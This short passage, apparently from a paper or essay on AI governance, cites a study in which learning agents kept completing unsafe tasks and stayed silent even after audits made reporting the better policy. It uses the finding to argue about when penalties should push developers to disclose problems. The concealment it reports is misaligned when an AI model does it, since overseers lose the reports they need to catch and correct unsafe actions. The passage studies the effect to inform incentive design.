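The timing of penalties may matter too. Many of Casheekar and Tangirala's agents kept completing unsafe tasks after audits had made reporting the better policy, because they had already learned to stay silent. If developers behave similarly, a penalty large enough to keep them reporting may be too small to make them start once they are used to secrecy.
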